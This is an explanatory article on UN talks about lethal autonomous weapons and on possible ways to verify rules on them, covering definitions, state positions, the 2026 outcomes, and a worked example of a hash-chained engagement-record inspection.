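The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes that governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mostly within this treaty. A group of government experts drafted "elements" of a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026 and adopted them by consensus on September 4, 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the result as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty.

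GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition doesn't depend on whether a system uses machine learning, so it would cover both the Harpy, which has a stored library of radar signals, and a drone with a trained image network.

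The final definition depends on a system's capability. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that a system's intended purpose was irrelevant and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing." This makes the definition hard to evade but also hard to check. A drone whose operators approve every attack would still qualify if its software could attack without their approval, and observers can't rule out that capability by watching the drone.

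The chair gave "specific group of targets" much the same meaning as the similar term in the Pentagon's directive. The people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, so a weapon still counts as autonomous if they give it only a class of target.

Under one safeguard in the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Mission parameters are limits such as the area, the duration and the types of target, not the trained numbers inside a network. A drone that adjusted its image network in flight but kept to the same area and target list might comply, while one with a hand-written rule that doubled its search area whenever it found nothing would not.

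Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers at a January 2026 consultation raised concerns about the machine-learning wording and about continuous updates. Turkey's statement on the last day shows that a provision on mission parameters was still in the text. Turkey interprets the provision as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a human has authorized. The statement is not evidence that the reference to machine learning also survived.

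Another deleted requirement would probably have affected learned systems more than rule-based ones, because networks are harder to explain than hand-written rules. The July 2026 draft called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped all four terms and that Russia and the United States, among others, had insisted on weakening the text. One delegate said in a United Nations transcript that the terms were a challenge because they have separate technical meanings. The final text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects, according to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

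### China's "unacceptable" weapons and the Red Cross's unpredictable ones

Learning is explicitly part of the category that China proposed in a 2022 working paper. China divided autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and gave five characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

- it is lethal
- no human controls it at any point in its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
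- it kills indiscriminately
- it evolves, learning from its environment and expanding its abilities beyond what people expected

The last characteristic describes online learning, so a frozen model would not have it. If a weapon must have all five characteristics, which is the most natural reading, almost no weapon would qualify. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, and a developer could avoid the label by adding an off switch to a drone that learned in flight. China could therefore support a ban on this category and give up very little.

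The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) starts from a weapon's effects. In 2021 it called for a ban on unpredictable weapons, including those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends a similar provision in the July draft, which prohibits using these weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The ICRC also asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

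The ICRC's test applies whether or not a system learned its behavior, but a learned system may be less likely to pass. The program that misidentified missiles in overhead views while reporting 90 percent confidence would have had unpredictable effects in an attack. The Patriot would also have had difficulty passing, because nobody anticipated how its hand-written criteria would apply to a friendly jet with a dead transponder.

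| Proposal | A frozen image network | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft on mission parameters | Complies if the mission limits stay fixed | Fail if they can widen the mission by themselves |
| ICRC on effects | Depends on the mission and the test evidence | Depend on the same things |
| China's "unacceptable" category | Outside it, because the network does not learn in use | Outside it, for the same reason |

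### What governments decided in the fall of 2026

The experts' text is not a treaty, and the decision on what to do with it fell to a CCW review conference in November 2026. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favor of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them are CCW members, about 55 percent of the membership, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Reuters (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States were among those opposing a new binding instrument, arguing that existing law was enough.

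The conference ended on November 21 with a compromise. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed starting negotiations. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the outstanding issues.

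The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has shown broader support. In October, 163 states backed a nonbinding resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The assembly also arranged a three-day exchange on military AI in June, which the United States did not attend, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI Military Domain* (2026).

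The United States and China may have agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two countries' leaders had agreed to this, but no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Without a text, it is unclear whether "involved" means approving each attack or only switching on the weapon, so inspectors have nothing to check.

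### Three rules an inspector might have to check

None of the proposals includes detailed inspections, but it's possible to work out what different rules would demand of an inspector:

| Rule | What the inspector must establish | Must the inspector know how engineers produced the behavior? |
|---|---|---|
| A human approves every engagement | Which engagements took place, and who approved each one before the weapon fired | Usually not |
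| No learning during use | That nothing learned changed between takeoff and landing | Yes, enough to know which stored values are learned |
| No learned target selection | That training produced no part of the function that chooses targets | Yes, including its history |

If a rule requires an operator to approve every target, a drone violates it by firing even one shot without approval, whether it runs a behavior tree or a neural network. An inspector can therefore check compliance without examining the drone's software.

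The rule is harder to check if it bans weapons that can attack without an operator, as well as the attacks themselves. Engineers could comply by putting an interlock between the software and the weapon, which would keep the firing circuit disconnected until an operator's console sends a coded signal. An inspector would have to examine the circuit and its few lines of code, but could still ignore the neural network.

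A record of approval doesn't prove that anyone thought about the decision, but the time stamps would at least show if an operator had approved 40 targets in four minutes, an average of six seconds each.

Several governments would resist such a rule. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the September talks, Singapore's delegate said that an air defense system may have only seconds to respond to an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Israel argued that people can exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating limits and the planning of a mission. Even the ICRC said that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects, which doesn't always mean controlling the weapon directly. Militaries with automated defenses are therefore unlikely to accept this rule, even though it is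 the easiest of these to verify.

To check a rule against learning during use, an inspector could compare the network's parameters before and after a flight, but the treaty would first have to define learning. A guided munition may update its stored picture of a target as it gets closer, so that it can keep following the same vehicle. Most engineers would call this tracking, even though the picture changes in response to experience. A rule that covered it would prohibit some ordinary missiles. But if the rule exempted all short-term memory, a developer could build a network that adapted within a single flight and discarded the changes on landing.

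A rule against **learned target selection** has the same problem with definitions. In the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, a trained network reportedly recognized objects, but a hand-written rule may have picked which one to attack. If recognition counts as part of selection, the rule prohibits most weapons that find targets by camera. If it doesn't, a developer can comply by adding a single "if" statement after the network to pick the target.

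The evidence for this rule is also one-sided, because training records can prove that a function was learned but no record can prove that it wasn't. If an engineer secretly distilled a network into a decision tree and then deleted the network, an inspector would need to find the deleted network to show that the rules were not hand-written.

### How the methods would work

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that militaries keep a tamper-evident record of every engagement, including what the operator saw and ordered and who was accountable. The military would keep the records secret but give a treaty organization a short code computed from each one. If someone later questioned an attack, the organization could ask for that record and use the code to check that nobody had altered it.

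The code is a cryptographic hash, a number that a standard formula calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. If the formula is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The hash also doesn't reveal the file's contents, unless the file is so short that someone can guess them.

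Records work well for the human-approval rule, but they are only as reliable as the device that writes them. If the drone's own software writes "approved" automatically, the hash will show only that nobody changed the false entry afterward. A separate console that each operator unlocks with a personal key would make false approvals harder to record.

A state could declare the hash of each program and model file that its drones carry, and inspectors could later recompute the hashes from a real drone's storage and compare them. A match would show that the drone contains the declared file, but not that the file is harmless or hand-written. Inspectors couldn't tell from a mismatch how significant the change was, because correcting a spelling mistake in an error message changes the hash as thoroughly as retraining the network.

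To check the rule against learning in use, inspectors could hash the parameter file before takeoff and after landing. They would have to separate it from files that should change, such as flight logs and maps. Comparing the hashes would miss changes in temporary memory, which disappear when the power goes off.

**Witnessed tests.** Inspectors could watch a drone encounter targets while approval to fire is withheld, to confirm that it doesn't shoot. They could also replay recorded sensor data to the flight computer on a bench, so that the inputs are identical each time. To look for learning, they could run one encounter, then a thousand others, then the first again without a restart. If the computer responds differently to the first encounter the second time, it may have learned something, although a random draw or the ordinary memory of a tracking program could also change the response.

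In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the Geneva group, Stop Killer Robots objects that simulations indicate how a system will behave only if it is simpler and deterministic. The warning is fair for complex systems, but a deterministic neural network can also behave in ways its testers didn't expect.

Software can also behave well only during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with hand-written code that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test ended. A drone's software could detect an inspection from the location, the date or the absence of engine vibration.

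Inspectors could read the code and model files in a closed room on the host's computers and leave without copies. They would check the rule against learning during use by searching for code that adjusts parameters. They would check the rule against learned target selection by tracing each step from the camera to the decision to attack and asking where every table of numbers came from. They would then watch engineers build the installed program from the code they had read, because otherwise the host could fly a different program from the one it showed them.

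This is the most informative method and the least acceptable to governments. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text requires no sharing of "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". Even the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has unusually intrusive inspections, lets a state protect its secrets during a challenge inspection by covering equipment and logging off computers, which would leave a software inspector little to examine.

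A treaty could restrict a drone's hardware by requiring a firing interlock, a radio that lets an operator approve or cancel an attack, or memory that the drone cannot write to in flight. Inspectors can photograph and seal such parts without seeing the software.

A limit on processing power would be a poor way to prohibit learning, because a small network needs little of it. Read-only memory is better suited to the rule against learning in use, because it stops the drone from saving new parameters. But the drone could still copy the parameters into working memory and adjust them there until it landed.

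Each method also has to cope with attempts to hide something:

| Method | Secrecy | Replacement software | Undeclared copies | Updates after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement records | States open only the disputed records | Still useful if a separate device writes them | Miss any drone that keeps no records | Still useful, for the same reason |
| Software hashes | Reveal almost nothing | Detect it if inspectors read the right storage | Miss drones that inspectors never see | Detect them at the next visit |
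| Witnessed tests | Reveal how well the weapon performs | Apply only to the version tested | Miss them | Become out of date |
| Code and model inspection | Reveals the most | Needs a hash to link the code to the drone | Misses them | Becomes out of date |
| Hardware limits | Reveal components | Still apply to any software | Miss them | Still apply until someone changes the parts |

None of the methods in the table work against undeclared copies. Software is also unusually easy to replace, even in flight, as the YFQ-44A test showed. If a drone carries two programs, inspectors need the hashes of both and a record of which one was in control.

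### One inspection, from declaration to challenge

In this invented example, which uses only the methods above, countries A and B agree that a human must approve every engagement and that their drones must not learn during use.

Country A declares 40 drones that run release 7 of its software. Its engineers build the release in front of inspectors, hash each file separately and give the list of hashes to the treaty organization. A copy of release 7 stays in a safe in country A, under both sides' seals.

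Each attack then produces a record Rₖ with the time, the drone, the picture the operator saw and the operator's approval, which the operator signs with a personal digital key. Country A can't simply hash a short record. If it contained only one of 1,000 operators, a yes or no, and the second of the day, there would be about 173 million possibilities, and a computer could try them all until it found the matching hash. The console therefore adds a secret random number rₖ and calculates

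eₖ = H(rₖ ‖ Rₖ)

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ eₖ)

where H is the hash formula and ‖ means that the console joins two pieces of data end to end. The second line links each record to all the earlier ones. Every midnight, country A sends the latest value of h to the treaty organization.

On March 3 country A carries out engagements 212 to 220. The organization holds h₂₁₁ from the night before and now receives h₂₂₀. On March 20 country B complains that a drone struck a truck at 14:10 on March 3 without human approval.

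Country A identifies the strike as engagement 215 and hands over R₂₁₅ and r₂₁₅. For the other eight engagements that day, it hands over only the values of e, which reveal nothing about them. Inspectors recalculate the chain from h₂₁₁ and compare the result with the h₂₂₀ they received on March 3. If the two match, country A has not rewritten the record since then.

According to the record, someone used operator 17's key to sign an approval for the attack at 14:09:52, six seconds before launch. Inspectors can judge whether the stored picture shows a truck and interview the operator about what happened in those six seconds.

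Inspectors also need to know whether country A left any attacks out of the log, because a hash chain protects only the records entered in it. Country A had 400 warheads and has 180 left, which matches the 220 engagements in the log. If only 175 remained, country A would have to explain the five missing warheads, perhaps as losses or test shots.

To check the software, inspectors select ten of the 40 drones at random. If four drones had undeclared software, the chance of missing all four would be

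(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

so the inspectors would have a 70 percent chance of finding at least one. With 20 drones the chance would rise to about 95 percent. Both figures assume that the country presents all its drones and has no time to reinstall release 7 before the visit.

One of the ten does not match. Country A says it installed release 7.1 on March 15 to fix a navigation fault. Because the declaration lists each file separately, inspectors can confirm that the image network's parameters are unchanged and that only the navigation program differs. They compare the new program with the sealed copy of release 7 and find no code that adjusts parameters. Country A should have declared the update, but the evidence suggests a paperwork error.

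The complaint about human approval is now fairly well answered, without anyone having to find out how the drone recognizes trucks. The evidence about learning is weaker. The drone that struck the truck was destroyed in the attack, so the other drones' files on March 20 can't prove what software it was running on March 3. A sealed chip that recorded the software's hash at launch would fill this gap, but country B would have to trust a chip that country A had installed.

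### Are rules worth having if inspectors can't fully check them?

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2013 that a ban on autonomous weapons would be unworkable, partly because weapons become autonomous in small steps and it is hard to say at which step the ban should apply. Software is also harder to verify than missiles. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could use X-ray images to tell a prohibited missile stage from a permitted one, but a neural network of four million parameters at one byte each takes up only four megabytes, about as much as a photograph, and anyone can copy it in seconds.

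A government could also keep prohibited software in storage until a war began. Until then, its engagement records would contain no violations for inspectors to find. This is a strong objection to treating inspections as a guarantee of compliance.

Partial verification can still make cheating riskier. If a continuing violation has a 30 percent chance of discovery each year, and the years are independent, the chance of discovery within five years is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. A military can avoid this risk by keeping the software in storage, but then it can't rely on the weapon because it hasn't tested it. It can hide many of the tests by running them in simulators, but satellites and informants could notice any it runs in the open air.

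Inspectors may learn more from people than from hardware. In a 2025 paper on international agreements about large-scale AI, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification, ranging from security features in chips to whistleblower programs. The technical layers suit data centers much better than drones, because data centers are large and stay in one place. Whistleblowers could help in either case, since an engineer who worked on a secret network would know things that inspectors could not learn by comparing files.

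Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that reduce suspicion without proving compliance. The December 2025 draft encourages states to exchange their practices for the legal review of weapons, with allowances for national security and trade secrets. Brazil submitted a working paper on using a technical standard from IEEE, an engineers' association, as a confidence-building measure, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). Governments could also publish how they test a model after retraining, or promise to warn one another when an autonomous aircraft malfunctions near a border.

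Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement of the last kind in 2021. They modeled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft that met at close range. The 1972 agreement had no inspectors, but each navy could see whether the other kept to the rules, and officers met regularly to discuss complaints. A similar agreement for drones could require them to keep a minimum distance from crewed aircraft. Each side could check that distance by radar without knowing anything about the drones' software.

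Rules on use have the same advantage. If a treaty allowed autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, investigators could often judge a violation from what the weapon hit. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to normal service. Under the ICRC's proposal, the bus would never be a lawful target for an autonomous weapon, so investigators would not need to reconstruct what information the weapon's software had about the passengers. They would still need evidence that the weapon had attacked autonomously, which an engagement record could provide.

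Limits on time and area would also be easy to check if they contained numbers. Radar operators can tell whether a drone searched for more than two hours, for example. But the measures in the Geneva text contain no numbers, as the ICRC's delegate acknowledged in the United Nations transcript. Russia also wants each state to choose its own methods of control. A government could therefore describe almost any mission as limited.

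The CCW's 1995 protocol bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspections, yet no military is known to have used such weapons widely since. But blinding lasers offered armies little they couldn't achieve in other ways, whereas autonomous drones can keep attacking after jamming cuts their radio links. Governments therefore have a much stronger reason to break a rule on autonomy, and more reason to suspect their rivals of breaking it.
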